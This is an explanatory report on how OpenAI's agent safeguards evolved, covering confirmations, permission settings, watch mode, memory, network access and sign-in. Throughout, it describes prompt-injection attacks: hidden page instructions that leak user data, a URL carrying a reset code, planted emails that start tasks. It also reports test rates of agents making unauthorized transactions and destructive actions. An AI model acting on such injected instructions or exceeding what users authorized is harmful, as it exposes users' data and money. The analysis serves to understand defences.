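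The general score did not improve from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.5, and it may not have improved with the next generation either. Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives 94% for general confirmations and 98% for each of the other two categories, apparently for the Terra version. One possible explanation is that the remaining cases are ambiguous, like the shared document, and the model and the people who wrote the test disagree about them. Scoring errors like those in the 2025 test could also keep the score down.

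In September, OpenAI published a test that measured what agents did rather than whether they asked. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks tricky, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files or accounts, but each could be completed safely. It ran them with and without a written confirmation policy, on by default for users, that told the model when to stop for approval.

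| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

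For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented more than half of the unintended outcomes and about four-fifths of the unauthorized transactions. It made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which had far fewer failures to begin with, though Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions still fell by more than a third. This is some of the best evidence that confirmations were still useful in late 2026, at least for payments. Astra's rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

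Near-perfect scores on the confirmation test need some caution, because Astra still made an unauthorized transaction in 4.3% of the relevant tests with the policy on. OpenAI designed those tasks to cause failures, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But a model can ask before every obvious payment and still fail when a task is confusing, perhaps because it doesn't recognise that a step will cost money or misreads what the user has already approved.

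### Whether users read what they approve

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices the mistake. The first Operator made consequential mistakes on 13% of tasks, and OpenAI said its safeguards cut that rate by about 90%. This is roughly the reduction one would expect if Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time and users caught every mistake they were asked about, which would leave an uncaught mistake in about one task in 100. If users caught only half of the mistakes they were asked about, it would be about seven in 100.

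People who have to approve too many requests may start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Operator's design created some risk of this. Willison noted that Operator "frequently asked users for confirmation to continue" in the launch demonstration. False alarms from the monitor would increase the risk, since someone who has just marked a meme caption as safe has less reason to read the next warning carefully.

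OpenAI's rule against asking at intermediate steps and the more precise monitor in February 2025 both helped limit the number of requests. OpenAI later counted excessive asking as a fault, and when it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on conversations typical of ChatGPT, it tracked how often the model was "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". Those tests covered chat in general, so they don't show how often a browser agent asked too much.

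The one-click button saves the user some effort, which is harmless if they have already checked the order, but it also makes it easier to approve an order without looking. The wording of the request probably matters more. Users can check the order in a few seconds if the request lists the items, the total and the delivery address, but they have to open the browser view if the agent only asks whether to go ahead.

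OpenAI's confirmation scores measure whether the agent asked, not what the user did next, so they don't show how much users read. Better evidence would be how often users rejected or corrected an action, or caught errors that a tester had planted. These figures would be especially useful for payments. The agents almost always ask before making one, so if a wrong payment goes through, the most likely reason may be that the user approved it without noticing the mistake.

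OpenAI could try to raise the general score from 94% towards 100% by training models to ask whenever they are unsure. But users would then see more requests about less serious actions, such as calendar entries and moved files, and might pay less attention when the agent asked about a payment.

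## Who decides when the agent must ask

OpenAI launched Operator with a single confirmation policy, which it trained the model to follow. For o3 Operator, OpenAI (2025) used training data that taught the model the company's own "decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals".

In March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI began training its models to follow two written policies. OpenAI writes one, which covers high-risk actions. The other comes from developers who use OpenAI's API to build the model into their own products. If the two conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's policy, because OpenAI trains its models to rank the company's instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's.

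Operator already had a written rule, in the system prompt that Willison quoted, so the main change was probably that OpenAI trained the model to follow different versions of the rule.

OpenAI gave three reasons for the change. It could correct the policy quickly if it found a problem, developers could adapt the policy to their products, and users might one day adjust it too, "for example, to make it stricter in some areas". Users did not have that option at launch. OpenAI repeated the first two reasons for GPT-5.5 in April and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, but left out the one about users both times.

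### The policy OpenAI recommends to developers

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers written around GPT-5.4, sorts actions by how much the user must be involved. The agent can take some actions if the user's original request explicitly allows them. It must ask for confirmation immediately before others, and it must leave a few for the user to carry out. The table compares this advice with Operator's rules.

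| Action | Operator, 2025 | Advice to developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, deleting or sending something | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| Moving a file | Confirmation | Original request can be enough |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | Takeover | Confirmation |
| Logging in to a site the user asked to visit | Takeover | Original request can be enough |

The advice is looser than Operator's rules in the last three rows. But it applies to products that other companies build, and ChatGPT's own rules can be stricter. For instance, users still enter their own passwords in the Cloud browser.

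The user must take over only for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a barrier, such as a paywall or a browser's warning about an insecure connection. Requiring this for paywalls seems to protect the publisher more than the user.

The guide is stricter than Operator's rule about personal information, because the agent can't always wait until the final step to ask. OpenAI now tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so the agent should ask before it types a phone number or a medical detail, unless the user has already approved that specific use. Opening a web address that contains such data also counts as sending it.

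Under the guide, an agent may also group several risky actions into one confirmation if they are well defined and about to happen. For example, it could ask once about 20 corrections to a shared document. When the agent asks to share data, it should state what it will share, who will receive it and why.

Only what the user types counts as permission. If a tenant pastes in a landlord's email that says "Please pay the deposit today" and asks the agent to summarise it, the agent has no authority to pay. If the tenant types "Pay the deposit", the agent may start, but it should still ask for confirmation immediately before paying.

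### What a developer can loosen

OpenAI presents these levels as advice and provides sample instructions for developers to adapt. A company whose agent updates stock records all day could write a policy that lets it edit those records without asking. A law firm could require approval before its agent uploads any file, even if the lawyer's first request mentioned the upload.

It is less clear what happens if a developer tries to remove a confirmation that OpenAI recommends keeping. OpenAI says in the system cards that its own policy covers high-risk actions, but it doesn't list them. They probably include payments and important messages, since OpenAI tests confirmations for those separately. But a developer can't tell from the guide whether the model would follow a policy that allowed it to send a routine delivery notice without asking.

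OpenAI also hasn't published a score for how well the models follow an altered policy. It reports one set of confirmation results for each model, and a model that ignored every developer's policy and always used OpenAI's could do well on that test. A fuller test would give the same model several policies and check whether it asks when a policy adds a requirement and stops asking when a policy removes one.

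Some indirect evidence suggests that the models respond to written policies. In the workplace tests from September 2026, OpenAI ran each model with and without its confirmation policy. With the policy, unauthorized transactions fell from 33.5% to 5.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 24.6% to 4.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer who replaced OpenAI's policy with a weaker one might therefore lose some of that protection. But the tests compared OpenAI's policy only with no policy, so they don't show how the models would respond to one that differs in a few details.

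Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September, come closer to such a test because OpenAI wrote a custom policy for them. They work for long periods and can start tasks on their own. In a harder version of the workplace tests, OpenAI compared dots with the same model, GPT-6 Astra, running under the default policy of Codex, its coding agent. The overall rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% for dots and slightly higher for Codex, so the model was not noticeably less safe under the custom policy. The policy's wording may not explain the small difference, because the software for dots also gave the policy higher priority than Codex did.

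OpenAI also used its ability to change the policy quickly when testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. It retested some of the scenarios, including ones in which the user had told a dot never to ask permission, and reported that the revisions mitigated the problems in those scenarios. Users apparently can't switch off every confirmation just by telling a dot not to ask.

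### When the developer's software gives the approval

The Agents API leaves more decisions to developers. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes a service in which OpenAI runs the agent and keeps track of its work, while the developer's application sends it tasks and receives the results. OpenAI released the service in public beta on 10 September 2026. On 29 September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI added a browser that it hosts, "with website access approvals and sign-in handled by your application".

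Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant this way. When the agent needs a new website, the company's application has to handle the request. It could ask the customer, as ChatGPT does. It could presumably also approve a fixed list of airlines automatically and ask the customer only about other sites. One product could therefore ask far more often than another that uses the same model and browser.

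OpenAI's sample code for developers who run their own browser shows how software can answer a request for confirmation. In one example from a later version of the guide, the model fills in a visitor badge for someone called Mira. A function named "confirm" lets the model type that name and click the button that creates the badge without a person's approval, and rejects anything else.

This can be safer than asking a person. Fatigue doesn't affect the function's checks, and a malicious instruction on the page can't make it accept a different name. But it works only because the developer knows exactly what the agent should do. A function for booking flights would have to evaluate prices, dates and cancellation terms that the developer could not list in advance. In OpenAI's own demonstration of a reservation, a person must approve the form before the agent submits it.

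OpenAI keeps some control even here. Its API can raise its own safety checks, which stop one of the sample programs until someone deals with them. OpenAI advises developers to add human approval for these checks only if their application can support it.

Since 30 October, developers in eligible projects can also turn on automatic review, which has another model approve or deny supported requests based on the conversation and the risk. OpenAI tested a similar reviewer for dots, using 30 altered examples in each of six categories of disallowed action. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. This weakness matters because asking the user would help most in those cases.

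### Which websites ChatGPT may open

ChatGPT users got a more limited choice. In the Cloud browser's settings, OpenAI lets them decide how ChatGPT gets permission to open a website it has not used before:

- **Always ask:** the user reviews every request.
- **Auto approve:** ChatGPT checks the address and asks only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow:** ChatGPT may open any site. OpenAI marks this option as "not recommended".

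"Always ask" is the default, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also found. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting. For example, someone could select "Always allow" but still block their bank's site.

These settings don't control what ChatGPT may do once it is on a site. Suppose a user asks it to book a driving test. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT first asks to open the licensing office's website. If the user agrees, it finds a slot and fills in the form. It should then ask again before confirming the booking, even though it already has permission to use the site.

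Under "Auto approve", the user would probably see only the second question. "Always allow" removes the first question altogether but keeps the second. OpenAI describes no Cloud browser setting that turns off confirmation for bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or commit the user to something.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it advises against "Always allow", but one likely reason is that a visit can do harm before the agent tries to book anything. The agent might land on an imitation of the licensing office's site that charges an extra fee. Or hidden instructions on a page might lead it to open a web address containing the user's date of birth, which would give that information to whoever runs the site. OpenAI advises developers to have agents ask before opening such an address, but an agent that has followed hidden instructions may not ask. If the agent had to ask before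 visiting an unfamiliar site, the user would have another chance to notice the problem.

"Always ask" also has a drawback. If a user wants the cheapest flight and ChatGPT checks eight new travel sites, the user may have to answer eight questions before it finds anything. By the last one, they may be approving requests without reading them. "Auto approve" could then be safer if ChatGPT is good at spotting suspicious addresses, but OpenAI has published no figures on how often this check is right.

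### Permissions for connected apps

ChatGPT can also act through connected apps, such as an email account or a calendar, without opening a web page. In June 2026, OpenAI's permission levels for these apps were "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". The names suggest that ChatGPT would ask before every action, before any change, or only before important actions.

By about late August, OpenAI had different labels. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four:

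- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads information or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes low-risk changes without asking. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- **Allow all actions:** it takes any supported action without further approval.

The default appears to be "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI writes that this setting "applies when no account, workspace, app, or connection policy overrides it". It says this only about this level, so the sentence probably describes what happens if nobody changes anything, though it could just mean that other policies take precedence. OpenAI doesn't mention the June labels there, so it isn't clear whether the default changed along with the names.

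OpenAI doesn't list the low-risk actions either, but it gives examples of actions that may need more review, including sending an email, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and making a purchase. That leaves fairly minor changes, perhaps marking an email as read or labeling it.

"Allow all actions" is much looser than anything OpenAI offers for the Cloud browser, but OpenAI limits its use. Users can't make it the default for their whole account, although it may be available for a single app or connected account. ChatGPT may offer an "Always allow" button when it asks for approval, but not in employer-managed workspaces or for actions that require additional safety review. OpenAI's safety protections still apply after a user chooses "Allow all actions."

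The same task could require different approvals depending on how ChatGPT does it. When emailing a colleague through a webmail site in the Cloud browser, ChatGPT should ask before sending anything that commits the user or would be hard to undo. If it uses a connected email app with "Allow all actions" switched on, it may send the email without asking. ChatGPT often chooses which to use, and OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app when one can do the job.

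### Whether the limits are looser

An adjustable limit can be stricter for people who keep the default settings than for those who change them, so the table compares each control's default with the loosest option OpenAI describes.

| Control | Default | Loosest option |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site in the Cloud browser | Ask every time | Allow every site |
| Booking or paying in the Cloud browser | Ask | No looser setting described |
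| Acting through a connected app | Apparently, allow low-risk actions | Allow all supported actions, for one app or account |
| Confirmations in a developer's product | OpenAI's policy, plus any the developer adds | Unclear, because OpenAI doesn't list the actions it protects |
| Opening a site through the Agents API | The developer decides | The developer decides |

The website permission is an added control, and OpenAI set it to the strictest option by default. Even a user who chooses "Always allow" has roughly the same restrictions as an Operator user had, except on sites covered by Operator's blocklist or watch mode.

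The rule for bookings and payments in the Cloud browser also looks much like Operator's. But in connected apps, a user can now remove confirmations that ChatGPT agent was supposed to request before any consequential action, whichever tool it used. The default may also be looser, if the low-risk actions include things like moving a file, which was on Operator's list.

The limit is looser for developers' products in that the developer, rather than OpenAI, can now decide when some confirmations are required. Whether a product asks less often than Operator did depends on the developer. Its customers may not know what the developer chose, whereas ChatGPT users can check their settings.

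Employers can also choose for their staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September 2026 post for business customers, they can restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop applications and control uploads and downloads. Enterprise access to the model was off by default at launch. OpenAI said these controls were meant to let teams "start with a limited configuration and expand access over time", so it seems to expect many workplaces to loosen the limits as they get used to the agent.

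Usage figures would be the best evidence, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them for any of these settings. The "Always allow" option makes little difference if nearly everyone keeps "Always ask", but if half of users switch to it in their first week, the strict default protects them only briefly.

The figures would be especially useful for connected apps, where people can loosen the rule without opening the settings. A user waiting for ChatGPT to finish a task may see "Always allow" beside the button that approves a single action, and may choose it to get the task done without thinking much about the later actions it also covers.

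## Supervised browsing, memory and network access

Confirmations work only if the model recognises when to ask. ChatGPT agent also launched with three limits that didn't depend on this. It paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching, it couldn't use ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and its terminal could download little except images and certain datasets. OpenAI wrote of each limit in the July 2025 system card that it "may revisit this in the future".

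OpenAI listed six protections against prompt injection in that card and gave this warning only for these three. The others were safety training, automated monitors and confirmations. OpenAI said any change to watch mode would depend on its other protections and on what it learned from deployment. It gave no conditions for restoring memory or expanding the terminal's network access.

### How watch mode worked

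Watch mode came on when ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. While it was on, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI didn't publish a list of sensitive sites or say how long a user could be inactive before the agent paused.

Staying for the rest of the task could be tedious. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a flight time in their webmail and then compare hotels near the airport. The agent needs the mailbox for a minute, but the user also has to stay for the 20 minutes it spends on hotels. OpenAI didn't explain this rule. It may exist because the agent still has the emails in its context when it reaches the hotel sites, where it could encounter hidden instructions to reveal them.

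A confirmation requires a decision at one point, and the user can be away until then. Watch mode requires the user to be present throughout, but they don't have to do anything unless they see a problem. Each can catch errors that the other misses:

- A user asks the agent to archive newsletters, and it starts archiving messages from their child's school too. If it treats archiving as a minor step, it won't ask for confirmation. A user who is watching can stop it after the first few messages.
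- A user asks the agent to email a quote to Anna Reid, and it picks Anna Reed from the address book. Someone watching could easily miss this in the second before the agent clicks "Send". A confirmation that names the recipient gives them time to check.

Watch mode could detect whether the user was active, but not whether they were paying attention. Someone could keep the conversation open and scroll occasionally while talking on the phone.

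OpenAI also intended watch mode to let users catch mistakes when the agent failed to ask for confirmation. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent almost always asked before sending high-stakes messages, so watching probably added little protection for important emails. It would have helped more with less serious actions and with steps that never needed approval, such as opening a private message.

OpenAI also listed watch mode as a protection against users who ask for something harmful, which is surprising because such a user is unlikely to stop the agent. Having to stay present may make it harder to run many abusive tasks at once, but OpenAI didn't give a reason.

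Watch mode, which required the user to be present, applied only to the visual browser, so ChatGPT agent could read a user's Gmail through a connected app without the user present. At launch the agent couldn't act through connected apps, so it had to send email from the browser, where OpenAI required the user's "active oversight".

### Watch mode from Operator to the Cloud browser

The table shows where OpenAI required the user to be present in each product.

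| Product | Where the user had to be present |
|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Sensitive contexts, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and then for the rest of the task |
| Atlas, June 2026 | Specific sensitive sites, such as financial institutions |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | No requirement described, but it worked only on public pages |
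| Cloud browser, November 2026 | No requirement described, and it worked on some signed-in sites |

The rule seems to have changed little across the first three products. For Atlas, OpenAI mentioned financial institutions but not email. Financial institutions were only an example, so the omission of email doesn't show that the agent could work in webmail while the user was away.

OpenAI still listed watch mode on ChatGPT agent's help page in June 2026, and again in early September, after it had withdrawn the agent. The September version is weak evidence because other parts of the page were out of date, but watch mode may well have lasted as long as the agent did.

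In July, OpenAI already let the Cloud browser continue a task after the user left the conversation. Watch mode would rarely have been needed then, because the browser couldn't sign in to a mailbox or bank account.

When OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, it told subscribers they could "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". MacStories, which tried the feature the next day, also reported that work could continue with the app closed or the computer off. By late November, OpenAI had written on the Cloud browser's help page that a task could continue after the user turned off their phone, but would pause when it needed information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI didn't mention watch mode there.

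ChatGPT agent could already work on ordinary sites while the user did something else, and the phone app notified them when the task was finished. Even some signed-in sites, such as a supermarket's, may not have triggered watch mode. Letting users step away therefore relaxed the limit only on sites sensitive enough to have triggered watch mode.

Some of OpenAI's examples for the Cloud browser may meet that test because they involve medical, identity or financial information. They include checking the cost of X-rays through an insurance portal, filling in passport renewal forms, and updating records in accounting software. But without a list of the sites that triggered watch mode, we cannot be sure that ChatGPT agent would have required supervision for these tasks. None of the examples involves webmail or an online bank.

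OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it dropped watch mode. ChatGPT's release notes from July 2025 to the end of October 2026 contain no such announcement, but this is weak evidence because they also omit the launch of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI kept separate release notes for the agent, but they had only two entries in June 2026, neither about watch mode.

OpenAI may have dropped watch mode altogether, or the Cloud browser may still use it on a few sites, such as banks. The first seems more likely, because OpenAI says without qualification that a task can keep running after the user leaves, and it doesn't list the user's absence among the reasons a task might pause. A user could test this by signing in to webmail, asking ChatGPT to count a year's worth of receipts, and closing the conversation. If ChatGPT finished the count, OpenAI would no longer be requiring supervision on that site.

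### Safeguards when the user is away

A user who turns off their phone and steps away relies more on confirmations, because they can't stop a message they might have caught while watching. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 asked before 98% of important messages. If it did the same in ordinary use, about one in 50 would go out without the user's approval.

The agent can also start work while the user is away. ChatGPT agent could do this in a limited way, by repeating a finished task every week. Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro users have also been able to set ChatGPT Work to respond to a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel, or a change to a GitHub pull request. OpenAI gives the example of summarising an email that announces that registration is open.

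A stranger who knows the user's address could send an email that both starts a task and plants instructions for the agent. OpenAI says it guards against this by pausing actions that require approval until the user reviews them. This should stop the agent from paying a fake invoice, for example, but not necessarily from writing a misleading summary, which doesn't require approval.

OpenAI has also added monitoring that doesn't need the user to be present. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it announced additional checks for when an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. If the monitor detects a possible misinterpretation, it may pause or stop the conversation so the user can review it.

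This monitor does part of the job of a person watching. Its checking doesn't lapse through boredom, but it may miss a mistake such as choosing Anna Reed when the user meant Anna Reid. OpenAI didn't describe it as a replacement for watch mode, and announced it only for Astra, while ChatGPT Work also offers other models.

Users can still supervise the agent. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI doesn't mention in that article that the agent pauses when the user looks away, so watching seems to be optional.

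### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory lets it use details from earlier conversations, such as a user's allergies or the names of their children. OpenAI disabled memory for ChatGPT agent so that a prompt injection couldn't make the agent reveal those details.

Suppose a user told ChatGPT last month that they were pregnant, and now asks the agent to order a birthday present. The shop's page contains hidden instructions for the agent to type all the information it has about the customer into the delivery notes. Without memory, the agent can't reveal the pregnancy unless it comes up during this task. It could still leak the delivery address, or anything it had read in a connected app. The drawback is that the user has to repeat useful details, such as a shirt size.

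Disabling memory may also have kept malicious pages from planting false memories that would affect later chats, though OpenAI mentioned only data theft.

The restriction would protect more information now than at launch. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's memory drew on saved facts and past conversations. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it could also draw on a user's stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

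OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it enabled memory for ChatGPT agent before withdrawing the agent. But it gave the agent in Atlas something similar. That agent could use "browser memories", which are details Atlas stored from the sites a user visited, if the user had the feature on. Browser memories were on by default for new users, according to OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas*.

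Atlas's browser memories were separate from ChatGPT's own, so Atlas didn't simply reverse the July 2025 restriction. But they created much the same risk, because a malicious page could try to extract what the agent had learned from other sites. Users could turn browser memories off or stop Atlas from reading particular sites, which also prevented new memories of them. OpenAI suggested doing this for sites with financial or medical information.

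The evidence on whether ChatGPT Work uses memory is indirect. ChatGPT users can group conversations into projects and set a project to "project-only memory", which keeps its information separate from their other chats. On 14 August 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Work was not available in projects with this setting. One explanation is that ChatGPT Work uses the account's general memory and OpenAI can't yet confine it to one project.

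ChatGPT Work also shares files between tasks. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that each session had its own folder but could open the folders of his 171 earlier sessions. When two sessions ran at the same time, file changes made in one were immediately visible in the other.

These files can act as a kind of memory, regardless of the user's memory settings. If ChatGPT Work saved a spreadsheet of someone's debts in May, an injection in a recipe-planning task in June could include an instruction to look for it. Ordinary ChatGPT chats each start with no saved files, which avoids this problem. Willison didn't test whether an injection could get at old files, and OpenAI may have safeguards he didn't see.

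The case is clearer for dots, OpenAI's personal agents. When OpenAI began letting users text their dots on 28 October, it said the text conversation shared "the same memory" as the dot in the ChatGPT app. Dots also have their own cloud computers and work between conversations, so by then OpenAI was letting at least one kind of agent combine memory with unattended work.

Only the user can text their dot, so strangers can't text it instructions. They could still plant instructions in a web page or email that the dot reads. OpenAI didn't mention its earlier reason for disabling memory, or explain in these notes why the risk had become acceptable.

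Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have also been able to see many of the memories behind a response and correct or delete them. The list helps users find out what ChatGPT has stored, but it appears after the response, when an agent may already have typed the information into a form.

### The terminal's internet access

When ChatGPT agent ran code in its terminal, OpenAI limited its network requests to GET requests for images, certain datasets (including commonly used government ones) and associated information. A GET request asks a server for something, such as a picture, whereas other kinds of request are designed to send data, such as the contents of a form.

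Under these rules, the agent could download official unemployment figures and chart them, but it couldn't use the terminal to install a software package from the internet or upload the chart to a company's server. It could still submit forms in its visual browser, where watch mode and confirmations applied.

Allowing only GET requests doesn't prevent all leaks, because the address can carry information. An attacker could instruct the agent to download a picture from an address that ends in the user's password reset code. The server's owner could then read the code from the request, even if the picture didn't exist. Limiting downloads to approved sites would prevent this, but OpenAI didn't specify whether images had to come from such sites. It also had monitors and filters.

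OpenAI has since relaxed this limit considerably. In August 2026, Willison found that code in the cloud version of ChatGPT Work could reach the rest of the internet. He could have ChatGPT Work copy a project from GitHub, install the software the project needed, and use the project to interact with websites. Users could restrict access to a list of allowed domains, but the default appeared to allow all domains.

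In July 2025, the restriction applied to everyone who used the agent. With ChatGPT Work, people apparently have to set one up themselves, and many probably won't know they can.

OpenAI could have allowed limited network access. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could also install packages and copy projects from GitHub, but Willison noted that its list of allowed domains was very short. A short list permits many programming tasks while making it harder to send stolen data to an attacker's server.

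It isn't clear when OpenAI made the change. ChatGPT Work launched on 9 July, and Willison described the open access on 30 August. OpenAI's release notes for that period don't mention the change. The rules for ordinary chats have also changed without much explanation. Willison found in January 2026 that ChatGPT could install packages there, but by August it no longer could. He wished OpenAI kept better records of its changes.

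OpenAI set stricter limits on the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access the computer's other apps or files. It worked in the user's own browser, so harmful code might have done more damage than on a remote machine.

A user who blocks a site in the Cloud browser's website permissions might need to restrict code's access to it separately. OpenAI describes those permissions as browser settings, and Willison described the list of allowed domains as part of the environment that runs code.

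In June 2026, OpenAI made Lockdown Mode, a stricter option, available to everyone with an account. It limits access to the web and external services to reduce the risk of an injection stealing data. OpenAI listed agent mode, live browsing and file downloads among the restricted features. ChatGPT Work didn't exist yet, so the announcement doesn't cover how Lockdown Mode affects its code. Users have to turn Lockdown Mode on themselves, and they lose much of what makes an agent useful when they do.

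## Logging in to websites

Many errands, such as checking a bill or moving an appointment, require an account. In 2025, users had to take over the browser and sign in themselves to give the agents access to their accounts. OpenAI tightened this limit in July 2026, when its new Cloud browser allowed no logins. It then relaxed the limit by adding a sign-in form in August and saved passwords for dots, its personal agents, in December.

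### Signing in by takeover

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT agent when a parcel from a clothes shop will arrive. According to OpenAI, the login went roughly like this:

1. The agent reached the shop's login page, paused and asked the user to take control.
2. The user chose "Take over browser" from a menu, and ChatGPT stopped taking screenshots.
3. The user entered a username and password on the shop's own page, and a security code if the shop asked for one.
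4. The user returned control. Screenshots resumed, and the agent looked for the delivery date.
5. The shop's cookies stayed in the remote browser. These are small files that let a site recognise a browser that has already signed in, so the agent might not need a new login next time.

Handing control back to the agent could fail. OpenAI warned that the agent might have to restart its work or ask the user to take over again. Logging in didn't count toward the user's monthly message limit, which was 40 for Plus subscribers.

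Operator's logins worked in much the same way. *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of its instructions dated the day after launch, told it not to ask for credentials "unless absolutely necessary", and to use takeover mode when it did ask. Under these instructions, Operator should have looked up a train time in the public timetable before asking the user to sign in to the rail company's site.

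Takeover protected a password only if the user waited until takeover to enter it. OpenAI advised people not to type passwords into their messages, but ChatGPT agent seems to have accepted them there. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user described giving the old agent a test account's username and password so it could try out a website. The model could read a password sent this way, and the password stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it.

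### The password and the account

Takeover hid the password from the model, but the agent could still use the account once the user had signed in. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT agent could then read emails and files, share them, or change account settings.

Hiding the password was still worthwhile. People reuse passwords, so one leaked from a clothes shop might also open their email. A malicious page can't get a model to reveal a password it has never seen. Many sites also require the current password to set a new one, so an agent without it can't lock the user out that way.

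But an attacker can do a lot of harm without the password. They could hide instructions in a product review for the agent to send the next order to a different address, and the agent might need only the signed-in browser to do it. Giving the agent access to a mailbox is riskier, because an attacker could use the password reset codes in it to get into accounts the agent had never opened.

When the user returned control, ChatGPT resumed taking screenshots, which could include private details such as past orders and a home address. The screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of authorised staff and contractors could view them for certain purposes, such as investigating abuse.

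After login, the account relied on the other limits, such as confirmations and watch mode, for protection. OpenAI also suggested avoiding sensitive logins, signing out after finishing a task, and clearing the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions.

### The July 2026 restriction

At launch, the Cloud browser could not accept credentials, fill them in automatically or use a password manager. If a site required a login, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could show the user the page. The browser might save cookies, but OpenAI wrote that these did not let it sign in to websites.

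This rule also kept the agent out of accounts that the user had signed in to for it. The forum user with the test account signed in by hand in the Cloud browser and asked ChatGPT to carry on, but it refused. Asked why, it said it could not read or use a signed-in page unless the browser had a "dedicated secure-auth capability", which this one lacked. Models often explain their own limits badly, but this explanation matches OpenAI's help page. ChatGPT agent had been able to work in an account once the user logged in.

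ChatGPT could sometimes get the same information another way. For the parcel, it could take the tracking number from a connected email account and look it up on the courier's public page, which was one of OpenAI's examples. But it couldn't open the customer's account at the shop to start a return.

One former user of ChatGPT agent wrote in the thread that ChatGPT Work was "not equivalent to the previous Agent Mode" because it offered no secure way to hand over a login, and asked OpenAI to restore the agent or add the missing features. Another complained that OpenAI had given users no guide to switching, even though Work could not yet do everything the agent had done. These few posts don't show how many people relied on logins.

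Subscribers who had lost ChatGPT agent by mid-July went about six weeks without a remote browser that could use their accounts. Business customers may have waited longer, since OpenAI at first offered sign-in only on Plus and Pro. By late November, OpenAI's help page no longer listed that restriction.

The restriction didn't apply to the built-in browser in ChatGPT's desktop app. According to OpenAI, that browser already supported sign-in and password management in July, and ChatGPT could wait while the user signed in. This gave people on Mac and Windows computers an alternative, but not those who used ChatGPT only on a phone.

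OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why the Cloud browser launched without logins, and its post introducing ChatGPT Work doesn't mention the restriction. The simplest explanation is that the company had not finished the sign-in form, which would fit ChatGPT's answer about a missing capability. OpenAI may also have wanted more protection for a browser that keeps working after the user leaves. It doesn't seem to have objected to agents using signed-in pages in general, because it allowed this on the desktop.

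### The sign-in form of August 2026

Under the August rules, a user can ask ChatGPT Work to return the clothes. ChatGPT opens the shop's site and pauses at the login page. Before ChatGPT shows the user anything, a second model checks the sign-in request and where the password will go for signs of phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords, often with an imitation of a real site).

The user then gets a secure form, the site's address and a preview of its login page, and can also inspect the live site. They type the username, password and any security code into the form, which passes the username and password directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see these details and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. ChatGPT then continues the task while signed in.

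The phishing check addresses a weakness in takeover mode. If the agent had followed an advertisement to a fake copy of the shop, the user might have taken over there and typed in a real password. Operator's monitor might have flagged the page, but OpenAI described no separate check of the site before the user entered a password. The company hasn't said how often the new check catches fake sites, and people may look at the address less carefully if they think a model has already approved it.

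The table compares the two ways of signing in.

| | Takeover mode, 2025 | Sign-in form, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters the password | The user, on the site's own page | The user, in ChatGPT's form, with a password manager if they like |
| Check before sign-in | General monitor for suspicious pages | Separate phishing check, with the address and a preview |
| What the model sees | The account, but not the password | The account, but not the password |
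| What persists | Cookies that can keep the user signed in | Cookies that can keep the user signed in |
| What the agent may do next | Continue and ask before consequential actions, with the user present on sensitive sites | Continue and ask before consequential actions, apparently without the user present |

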